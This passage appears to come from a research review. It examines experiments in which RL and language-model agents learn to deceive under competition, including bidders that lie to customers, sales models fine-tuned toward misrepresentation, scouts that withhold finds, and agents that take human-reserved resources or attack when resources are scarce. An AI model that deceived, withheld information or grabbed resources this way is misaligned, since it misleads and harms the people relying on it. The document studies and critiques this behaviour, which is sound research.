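g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) × A ]

Here πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that agent j takes its action aⱼ, and A is how much better than expected the self-interested agent does. The gradient ∇ measures how small changes in the self-interested agent's network would alter that probability. The sum covers all the agents, so the algorithm calculates how each change in a message would affect every listener's behaviour. An agent without access to its listeners' networks would have to send messages and watch what happens, much as a monkey does with its calls, and might learn to deceive more slowly or not at all.

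A further experiment is the best evidence that competition mattered. Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent alone in one half of the grid and the team in the other, but still let them communicate. The agent's score was then the same with and without messages, and it did not learn to send false ones, although it did when it shared a half with the team.

That experiment changed whether the agents shared a resource, but not how much there was. An experimenter could easily vary scarcity in the same setting by changing the number of cells that count while keeping the number of agents and the episode length fixed. With more cells than six agents could visit in an episode, a rival's visits would do the others little harm. If scarcity favours deception, the decoder should read the self-interested agent's messages less accurately as the number of cells falls.

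### When misleading others is the agent's job

Some experiments reward deception directly, so researchers can measure how well agents learn it. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents in a game where most players did not know who was on which team. Four blue soldiers tried to rescue a general, one red soldier tried to find and kill him, and a neutral green player harvested trees. Blue soldiers had to use other players' behaviour to work out whom to trust.

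The researchers measured deception by how an action changes an observer's belief about the player's true role:

ρ = π(a | true role) / Σ P(z) π(a | z)

The numerator is the probability that a player with the true role would take action a. The denominator is the average probability of action a across every role z, weighted by how likely the observer thought each role was beforehand. A ratio below 1 means the action makes the observer less confident of the player's true role.

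Suppose an observer thinks a player is red with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.8. Red players shoot in a certain direction 60% of the time and blue players 5%. If a red player shoots in that direction, its ρ is 0.6/(0.12 + 0.04), or 3.75, and the observer's belief that it is red rises from 0.2 to 0.75. If it instead takes an action that red players take 10% of the time and blue players 30%, its ρ is about 0.38 and the belief falls from 0.2 to about 0.08.

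Deceptive agents received an extra reward of −log ρ. By Bayes' rule, ρ equals the observer's new belief in the true role divided by its old belief. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this bonus is the negative of Skyrms's measure of information about the true state. During training, each agent estimated the bonus by predicting how the other players would interpret its actions.

With the bonus, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 without it. They would have averaged 0.659 by relying only on how many players each team had, so their observations left them worse informed than if they had observed nothing. But confusing the blue players did not often win the game for the red player, whose score improved only from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale where defeat is −10 and victory is 10.

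Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive, although the game gave them opponents and a hidden identity. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was less valuable than they had expected, or too hard to learn. The green player did become deceptive without a bonus. The researchers suspect that once red players began to imitate green, the green player had to avoid looking green so that blue players would not attack it. Nobody competed with the green player for its trees, so its deception would have been a defence against mistaken identity.

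In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) also built deception into a role, this time with language models. In a simplified New York City, 150 Blue agents tried to reach their destinations while avoiding billboards, and 100 Red agents, seeking advertising revenue, tried to talk them into passing the billboards. No agent knew which side another was on. The two sides wanted the Blue agents to take different routes, though nothing was in short supply. A Red agent that openly sent Blue agents past billboards would be asking them to act against their own goal, so honesty was of little use in its task.

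All the agents started from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. After each simulation, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable, used a larger model to produce more examples, and trained the agents on them. They repeated this ten times. The share of Blue agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, though not steadily. At least 70.7% of Blue agents passed a billboard in every round, and the round with that lowest figure was not the round with the most arrivals.

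Blue agents rejected more than 90% of Red suggestions to go straight to a billboard, but most eventually passed one. In an analysis of 1,500 Blue journeys, 84.6% of agents that initially refused a Red agent's suggestion were later manipulated, by the researchers' criteria. Agents that met one Red agent passed a billboard 56.6% of the time, compared with 94.8% for those that met several. Persistence may explain some of that difference, but agents that wander for longer also meet more Red agents and pass more places. The measure also counts every billboard visit, whether or not bad advice caused it. Running the city without Red agents would show how many visits happen without their influence.

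Three-fifths of the agents in the city were on the Blue agents' side, so ignoring everyone would not have solved the Blue agents' problem. Later versions accepted more help from other Blue agents while still rejecting most direct suggestions to visit a billboard. This improvement was small compared with what the Red agents still achieved.

### Bidding for a contract

In many contests between language models, a third party, such as a customer, awards the prize. An agent can then win by misleading the third party, even if its rival knows that it is lying. This differs from a monkey's false alarm, which works only if it fools the rival.

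In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up 50 such contests. In one, a clothing brand wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only ten days but charges $6,500. Only one bidder can win the contract, which is the scarce resource. Each has a private description of its abilities and costs, and the customer sees only what the bidders say. The language model GPT-4o acted as the customer. In a separate role, it compared the bidders' statements with their private descriptions and counted the false claims. Its judgements of which statements were deceptive agreed well with those of two human experts.

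The researchers' "self-evolving" agents each took part in a session of five rounds, reviewed both bidders' statements and the results, and wrote down why they had won or lost. They then rewrote their own instructions. The researchers did not change the models' weights or select among competing variants. Each agent revised its instructions only once, so the results compare behaviour before and after that revision.

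The next table gives results for agents whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying.

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Deceptive statements before | Deceptive statements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
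| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Deception increased in all six models, but it was already common. Before any revision, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim. Most of the deception therefore came from how the models responded to the task, and experience of competing added to it.

The win rates are harder to interpret. The customer was told to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. Yet before revision no model in the table won more than 10% of its contests as the first bidder or 4% as the second, and the paper doesn't explain why. A rise from 6% to 48% only brings an agent to about the win rate expected if it chose its words no better than its rival. The deception figures are similarly puzzling. When a session has only one statement, the share of deceptive sessions should equal the share of deceptive statements, but for GPT-5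 they were 94% and 64%.

Ying and colleagues also ran controls with three of the models on ten of the contests. Before revising their instructions, some agents were advised to win honestly, some were encouraged to deceive, and the rest were told neither. Gemini won every contest after the advice to be honest, but it and Kimi also made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without the advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The agents seem to have put more false claims into fewer statements, so these wins were not a test of an honest strategy.

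The researchers next tried revised strategies from one contest on nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after encouragement to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest. They conclude that deception transfers better to new situations and describe it as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. A single revision cannot establish that stability. Doing so would require introducing honest bidders into a population of deceivers and following the results over many rounds.

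The contest also favoured liars because the customer never checked claims and bidders carried no reputation into the next contest. Suppose instead that the customer checks a bid with probability v, rejects any bidder it catches lying, and otherwise chooses the liar, whose false claims make it look perfect. A liar facing an honest bidder then wins with probability 1 − v. Two honest bidders each win half the time, so lying pays only if v is below one half. In this arena v was zero, so agents had little chance to discover whether honesty could win.

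Some of the agents' written reflections described deliberate choices to deceive. When they received no advice, Gemini chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Chen and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect a genuine intention, but the reflections make simple factual error a less likely explanation for the false claims.

### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write the message that most of them chose. A second version also trained the model to predict the reasons they wrote for their choices. The scarce resource was each person's choice,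 since every choice for one message was a loss for the other.

Neither the reward nor the models' roles required deception. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but training did not penalize a false message that won. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. The results below come from the version that also learned from people's reasons. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50%.

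| Contest | Model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama attracted more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. Larger performance gains did not reliably come with larger declines in honesty. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about two-fifths while its sales barely increased, whereas Llama's sales improved much more with a smaller proportional rise in misrepresentation. The paper's abstract makes some of this harder to see because it pairs Llama's 6.3-point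 gain in sales from one training method with its 14% rise in misrepresentation from the other.

Most of the improvement in some contests must have come from messages that the check did not find false. Even if every false sales pitch from the trained Llama had won, the other 97.4% of its pitches would still have won about 55% of their contests. The same calculation gives about 55% for Qwen on social media, where disinformation almost tripled. An honest strategy could therefore have achieved much of the gain in these contests. In elections, however, Qwen's false statements were common enough to account for its whole gain.

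Human readers also judged the trained Llama's product descriptions more persuasive than the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This result confirms the gain in sales but does not show that false claims caused it.

El and Zou attribute the rise in deception to competition, but their experiment did not vary competition. Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, and a company with no competitors could train its advertising in the same way. To separate the effect of competition from that of rewarding persuasion, they could let each simulated customer buy one product, both or neither, and reward the model for every sale. If false claims became just as common, competition for a single choice would not be needed to explain them.

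## How language-model agents communicate when resources run short

The language models in the last section changed as they competed, either through training or by rewriting their own instructions. Other researchers put finished models in a game over resources and record what they say.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied how agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 communicate when resources run short. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the same experiment in more detail. Four agents act as scouts for a settlement that starts with ten units of food and eight of water and uses one of each per round. The game lasts ten rounds, or until either supply runs out. Each scout sees only the region it is in. In every round, it writes a private plan and may send one public and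 one private message. It then moves, gathers a resource, deposits what it is carrying at the settlement, or does nothing.

Each scout also had a one-sentence goal. Aligned scouts tried to keep the settlement alive, while competitive scouts tried to finish with more resources than anyone else. Mixed groups had two aligned scouts, one competitive scout and one whose goal was to visit every region. Shi ran 50 games with each kind of group, or 2,000 turns per kind and 6,000 in all.

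| Group | Messages classed as deceptive | Messages per turn | Deceptive messages per 100 turns | Turns with planned deception | Turns with unplanned deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 0.86 | 23.25 | 4.75% | 20.10% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 0.74 | 14.20 | 10.15% | 12.20% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 0.41 | 7.95 | 24.65% | 6.15% |

Scouts with nothing to gain from misleading each other therefore sent the largest share of deceptive messages. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that competition favours deception, unless many of those messages weren't deceptive in the relevant sense.

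### What counted as a false report

Shi compared each report with a log of what the scout itself had seen. A report counted as a fabrication if it described a region the scout had never visited, or a resource or event the scout hadn't seen there. It counted as an omission if the scout had seen something happen and reported that nothing had. Vague wording about a large find, such as "some water" for five units or more, counted as a distortion. The rules covered only reports, so a scout that promised to deposit water and then kept it would not have counted as deceptive.

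Under these rules, a true message can count as a fabrication. Suppose one scout finds five units of gold in the mines and tells a second, which passes the news on. Because the second scout has never been to the mines, its message counts as fabricated, even though it misleads nobody. Shi chose this standard to measure whether agents claim more than they personally know. But aligned scouts have the most reason to pass on news, so the rule probably raises their fabrication rate the most.

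Other reports were plainly false. In one game, an aligned scout running GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, started in a forest with one unit of food and no water, but in the first round it reported finding three units of water there. The false report could only have hurt the settlement the scout was trying to save. Functional deception has to benefit the sender, so this looks like an error. Shi also describes most of the aligned scouts' fabrications as unplanned.

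The scouts' starting positions support that reading. In aligned groups, where all four scouts had the same goal, the two that started near food or water had deception rates of 18% and 23%, while the two that started in an empty plain and in a mine with only gold had rates of 38% and 39%. Shi suggests that position or the order of turns had some effect. Another possibility is that a model with little to report tends to make something up, in which case a food shortage could produce false reports without any rivalry.

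The exact rates are uncertain. An appendix to the thesis lists what appear to be the same games with rates of 32.44% for aligned groups and 17.51% for competitive ones, which doubles the gap between them. It also gives 42.35% instead of 24.65% for planned deception in competitive groups. Shi mentions revising the classification method, which may explain the different figures. The differences between aligned and competitive groups are in the same direction in both sets of figures and in games with GPT-5.4-mini.

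### Silence that leaves no message to check

Competitive scouts sent fewer than half as many messages as aligned ones. They also hoarded, spending 71% of their turns gathering and 9% depositing, compared with 56% and 17% for aligned scouts. Hoarding can hurt the rest of the group, but it is deceptive only if it gives someone a false impression.

Shi used GPT-5.4 as a judge to detect planned withholding. It compared each scout's private plan with the labels for that turn's messages to decide whether the scout had followed the plan. Deception counted as planned if a scout planned to keep a discovery private and then sent nothing, but as unplanned if it planned to keep quiet and made something up instead.

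In competitive groups, the scout sent no deceptive message in 93% of the turns with planned deception. Instead, it stayed silent or reported only part of what it knew. Planned and unplanned deception together occurred in 31% of turns for competitive scouts and 25% for aligned ones, but a researcher who checked only messages would have concluded that competition made the agents more honest.

However, the judge may have counted too much silence as deception, because it never saw what the scout had found. If a scout in an empty region planned to "keep information private" and said nothing, the judge could count it as deceptive even though it had nothing to hide. Shi and colleagues also encouraged such plans by telling each scout to think about "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and to include in its plan what it would not share. They describe their prompts as free of references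 to deception or strategy, but the instruction for the private plan contains the word "strategy". Since every scout received the same wording, the wording alone can't explain why competitive scouts planned deception five times as often as aligned ones.

The scout that started in the mines provides better evidence that a competitive goal makes an agent communicate less. It sent 7.3 messages per game in aligned groups and 2.5 in mixed groups, where it always had the competitive goal. The share of its messages classed as deceptive was almost the same, at 39% in aligned groups and 36% in mixed groups.

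Whether an agent's silence about a find misleads others depends on what they expect, as it does when a monkey stays quiet over fruit. Silence can even be evidence of a find. Suppose a region has spare water half the time, and a scout reports 20% of the time when there is water and 60% when there isn't. Silence then raises the probability of water from 1/2 to 2/3, so an attentive rival should go and look. The others would be misled only if they took silence to mean that the scout had found nothing. Researchers therefore need to record how often agents report with and without a discovery, then check what the listeners conclude.

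### Falling stocks and passing rounds

Fabrication rose between the first round and the last, from 15% to 32% of messages in aligned groups, from 5% to 36% in mixed groups, and from 8% to 41% in competitive groups. The 41% figure comes from only 46 messages.

As the settlement's stocks ran down, threats and losses also became more frequent, new supplies became rarer, and the end of the game got closer. Scouts received summaries of only their last two rounds, so they may have been confused about places they had visited earlier. They had also had more time to hear second-hand news, which counted as fabrication if they repeated it. Shi acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these causes, but still concludes that deception follows environmental pressure more than goals.

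Some of the increase could also come from how Shi calculated the rate. The calculation excludes an honest report that a region is empty and quiet, because it counts as "unverifiable", but includes a false report of food there. Suppose scouts send 10 false reports and 40 honest ones, a deception rate of 20%. If half of the honest reports are excluded for this reason, the rate becomes 10 out of 30, or 33%, with no change in behaviour. The effect seems small overall, since dividing the deceptive messages by all messages sent still gives about 27% for aligned groups. It could be larger in late rounds, when more regions are likely to be empty.

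Comparing the groups gives a rough check on whether low stocks were the cause. Competitive settlements that survived finished with about two units each of food and water, while aligned ones finished with about five of food and four of water. Yet competitive scouts had lower fabrication rates than aligned scouts in nine of the ten rounds. The groups' different goals might have hidden an effect of the shortage, but the comparison shows no sign that poorer settlements heard more false reports.

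Results from mixed groups running GPT-5.4-mini are similar. The scouts saved the settlement in 2% of games without step-by-step reasoning and in every game with a medium amount of it. Deceptive messages made up 24% of the total without reasoning and 21% with it. Deception was therefore only slightly more common when the settlement almost always collapsed, and the difference in reasoning could explain the gap.

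Shi's records could support a better test, which would compare poorer and richer settlements at the same round of different games. Their stocks must have varied, because scouts deposited different amounts. A new experiment could go further by starting some games with very little water and topping up the supply in others so that it never falls.

### Announcing one target and attacking another

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied agents that announced what they would do next. Twenty agents running GPT-5-mini each had about five neighbours they could attack. Each began with 15 blocks of industry and five of military force. An attacker needed more military blocks than its victim. If it had eight and the victim had five, both lost five, and the attacker stole up to three blocks of industry. An agent that lost all its industry to an attack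 was out of the game.

Some industry also uses up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could help the biosphere recover.

Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours which of them it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did on the following turn. They distinguished three kinds of false declaration:

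- a bluff, in which the agent announces an attack and doesn't make one;
- a diversion, in which it announces one target and attacks another;
- a backstab, in which it promises peace and then attacks.

The share of declarations that were false was 44% when the prompt did not give permission to lie and 65% when it did. Diversions accounted for most of the increase, doubling from 17% of declarations to 34%. Bluffs rose slightly, and backstabs made up between about 0.4% and 2% of declarations in every version.

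Some of these agents may have changed their minds. A turn passes between the declaration and the attack, during which the intended victim may build up its forces, lose its industry to someone else or leave the game. An agent that then attacks a better target counts as having lied, so the 44% is an upper limit on how often agents misstated their intentions. Changes of plan are a less convincing explanation for the jump to 65%, because permission to lie shouldn't make an agent's circumstances much less predictable. But telling a model that it may lie also suggests that lying is a useful tactic, so part of the increase may come from models following that suggestion.

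Backstabs made up a small share of all declarations. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents avoided backstabbing because they feared retaliation or because of something they had learned before the game. But an agent can backstab only after promising peace, so the share could also be small because agents rarely promised peace. If 4% of declarations promised peace and agents broke half of those promises, backstabs would make up only 2% of declarations. The proportion of peace promises that agents broke would be a better measure of whether they avoided backstabbing.

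Agents survived more often in games that permitted lying. The survival rate rose from 26% to 40% when they had no record of their neighbours' honesty, and from 32% to 47% when they did. These rates are averages for whole groups, so they don't show that liars did better than honest neighbours in the same game. The overall rate of false declarations was largely the same with or without the record.

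### When researchers change the supply

Bhandary and colleagues also came close to testing scarcity itself by starting some games with 2,000 units of biosphere and others with 10,000. With their starting industry, the 20 agents would use about 100 units a turn, so the smaller stock would last only 20 of the 40 turns, while the larger one would outlast the game. Every game with the smaller stock ended in extinction, and every game with the larger one ended with several survivors.

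The rate of false declarations stayed between 65% and 70% in this experiment. If that range covers both stocks, as it seems to, a fivefold difference in supply changed the rate by at most five percentage points. However, the prompt permitted lying in all these games, and that permission had already raised the rate. The biosphere was also the wrong resource for testing rivalry. Agents could steal industry from each other but could not seize the biosphere or keep others away from it, so a shortage of it gave them little reason to mislead each other about it.

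In half of the games, agents knew how much biosphere remained. This led them to make false declarations that were less often diversions and more often bluffs, at both stock sizes. It also led agents with the larger stock to preserve less of it, 57% compared with 73% when they didn't know the amount. (Bhandary and colleagues instead write in their abstract that the information reduced depletion.) With the smaller stock, knowing the amount reduced attacks from 284 per game to 223.

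Two studies from 2025 varied the supply of resources to study other kinds of misconduct. *Survival at Any Cost?* compared scarce, moderate and abundant conditions for agents that could take from a supply reserved for humans, and many models behaved less ethically when resources were scarce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami used a Sugarscape-style simulation in which agents must gather energy to survive. Agents shared when energy was abundant, but under extreme scarcity attack rates exceeded 80% in the strongest models.

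These results resemble those from Gathering, where trained agents fired on each other more when apples grew back slowly. Scarcity can evidently make models attack or take what they shouldn't. But an agent can do both openly, and one that can win by force has less need to lie. Strong capuchins, for example, rarely gave false alarms. Higher rates of theft or violence therefore don't show that agents are deceiving each other more.

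### Promises that the models never made

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six textbook games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. They wrote the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same situations. On average, the models did not follow their supposed announcements in 56.6% of cases.

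In one of the games, three fishermen share a lake, and each can catch between zero and five fish. If they catch more than nine between them, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The table shows what one fisherman can gain by breaking a promise while the other two keep theirs.

| Each fisherman's announced catch | Payoff for keeping the promise | Best alternative | Payoff for the alternative |
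|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Catch 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | None; a fourth fish collapses the lake | – |
| 4 | 0 | Catch 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the fisherman gains three fish and the others lose nothing. In the last, it breaks its promise by taking *less* than it announced, which saves the lake and gives the other two four fish each. Both count as lies in the 56.6%. In the middle case, the fisherman can't gain by lying because the announced catches already reach the lake's limit. In this game, the closer the announced catches come to the limit without exceeding it, the less a fisherman can gain by secretly taking more. This depends on the rule that one fish too many destroys everything, and it wouldn't hold for bananas on a platform.

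Models broke promises in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where their gain would harm the group. The two kinds of case came mostly from different games, so concern for others isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

A player that ignored its own announcement would still "lie" 66.7% of the time on average. The researchers assigned each action equally often, so such a player would contradict its announcement half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7% in groups of three, four and five, and Gemini 3 Flash (68.2%) and GPT-5 (63.9%) came close. The smaller of two Qwen models, at 29.4%, gave its announcement the most weight, and it often kept a promise when it could have gained by breaking it without harming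 the group.

High rates in this experiment look more like indifference to an assigned sentence than an attempt to mislead. The other players existed only in the prompt, so there was nobody to mislead. The models were told to maximise their payout, and their own announcements did not affect it.

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to review the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking. For most models, more than half of the explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers interpret this as the models pursuing payoff without reflection. That seems right, but the models had made no promises and the prompt requested only brief reasoning, so they had little reason to mention breaking one.

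### Lies planned in advance

In another experiment from his thesis, Shi let the models make their own announcements. Five copies of a model played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in three of the games. The figure in brackets is the share of those broken announcements that already contradicted the agent's private plan.

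| Model | Diner's Dilemma | Tragedy of the Commons (the lake) | Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% (99.9%) | 74.2% (54.2%) | 29.2% (4.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% (98.1%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 61.9% (44.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% (99.8%) | 10.2% (27.7%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |

No model was the most honest in every game. Llama broke the most announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and by far the fewest in the fishing game. GPT-5.2 planned nearly all its false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but hardly any in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to accept a loss to prevent a larger one for everybody. Shi suggests that GPT-5.2 sincerely announced that it would volunteer, then backed out after seeing that others had offered too.

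Players here had to announce something, so a player that wanted to conceal its intentions had to make a false statement. The scouts could stay silent, and most of those that planned to deceive did so without sending a false message. The rate of lying that researchers observe therefore depends partly on whether they let a model stay silent.

Agents can break most of their announcements without exploiting each other, as Llama's results in the Diner's Dilemma illustrate. Five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, so the average payoff is 3 minus the share of diners who order the expensive dish. The Llama agents averaged 2.99, so about 99% of their orders must have been cheap. If they also broke 98.4% of their announcements, they must usually have announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Shi describes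 them as doing the reverse, but that can't produce an average of 2.99. On these figures, the agents left the other diners better off by breaking their announcements than they would have by keeping them.

Groups that mix models come closer to exploitation. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent. Shi thinks that Llama treated announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, while the others ordered expensive ones. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last and had heard all the other announcements, which is consistent with Shi's explanation. But Llama agents ordered cheap dishes among themselves whatever they announced, so the Claude agents may have profited without needing to deceive it. Playing the same game without announcements would show how much the false ones contributed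 to the Claude agents' advantage.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90% of their announcements were false in the first round. By the fourth, both honestly announced that they would order the expensive dish. They earned 2 per round throughout. False announcements gained them nothing because the listeners didn't act on them.

These games also help separate the effects of scarcity and time, because the payoffs were the same in every round and nothing ran down. Of the 18 combinations of model and game, only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma broke more announcements as the rounds passed. Claude's rate of broken announcements in the lake game fell from 95% to 41%. More rounds do not generally make models less truthful, so the scouts' growing inaccuracy probably had some other cause. However, the comparison is loose, because it involves different models doing different things, and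 it can't show whether that cause was the shrinking supply, the more frequent threats or the way Shi classified the messages.

### Error, instructions and imitation

The rates of 29%, 44% and 57% from these experiments measure different things. Shi compared the scouts' reports with what the scouts had seen, while Bhandary and colleagues compared declarations with later attacks. The 57% is how often models departed from announcements that people had written for them, and unlike the reports and declarations, those announcements had no listener.

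The judgements about planning and awareness also depend on language models. Shi first searched the scouts' plans for words such as "strategic" and "private", and about 94% of the plans this flagged were false positives. When he reviewed the cases that GPT-5.4 flagged, he found that fewer than 5% were wrong. However, the same model had written the plans, and a correct judgement about an agent's stated intention does not show whether the agent had anything to conceal. Comparing declarations with attacks needs no judge, but it counts every change of mind as a lie.

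Simple error explains many of the scouts' false reports. Chen and colleagues propose that a false statement looks strategic if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, but the scouts' fabrications were most common where they were useless or harmful to the sender. Withholding looks more strategic by this test, because scouts planned to withhold information far more often when the competitive goal made it worth keeping.

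Even there, the scouts may have been following instructions. A prompt that tells a model to finish with the most resources, and to consider what it should keep private, already contains most of the strategy. The same applies to prompts that tell agents they may lie. The behaviour could still be harmful, because people who deploy agents also give them competitive goals. But changing one sentence in the prompt could change the behaviour a great deal, and none of these experiments removed the invitation to withhold information while keeping the competition.

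A third possibility is that the models were playing a part, as if continuing a story about a starving settlement or warring neighbours. The scouts' private messages hint at this. In competitive groups, 44% of private messages were deceptive, compared with 16% of public ones, although the game had no built-in penalty for being caught. Shi suggests that the models had absorbed human norms about public and private speech. However, those groups sent only 87 private messages, and aligned scouts showed a similar but smaller difference, with 40% of private messages and 25% of public ones being deceptive.

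Researchers could test for role-play by changing the story but keeping the payoffs. For example, they could replace food, water and rival scouts with three kinds of token and some numbered accounts. If the agents still withheld as much information, the story could not be the main reason. If they became open, the story of a dying settlement had probably influenced them more than the value of the water.

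Imitation could also produce behaviour that looks calculated. The Diner's Dilemma and the Tragedy of the Commons appear in many textbooks, along with the advice that a self-interested player should ignore non-binding promises. A model that announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one may have worked out that this benefits it, or it may be repeating the textbook answer, and its order would be the same either way.
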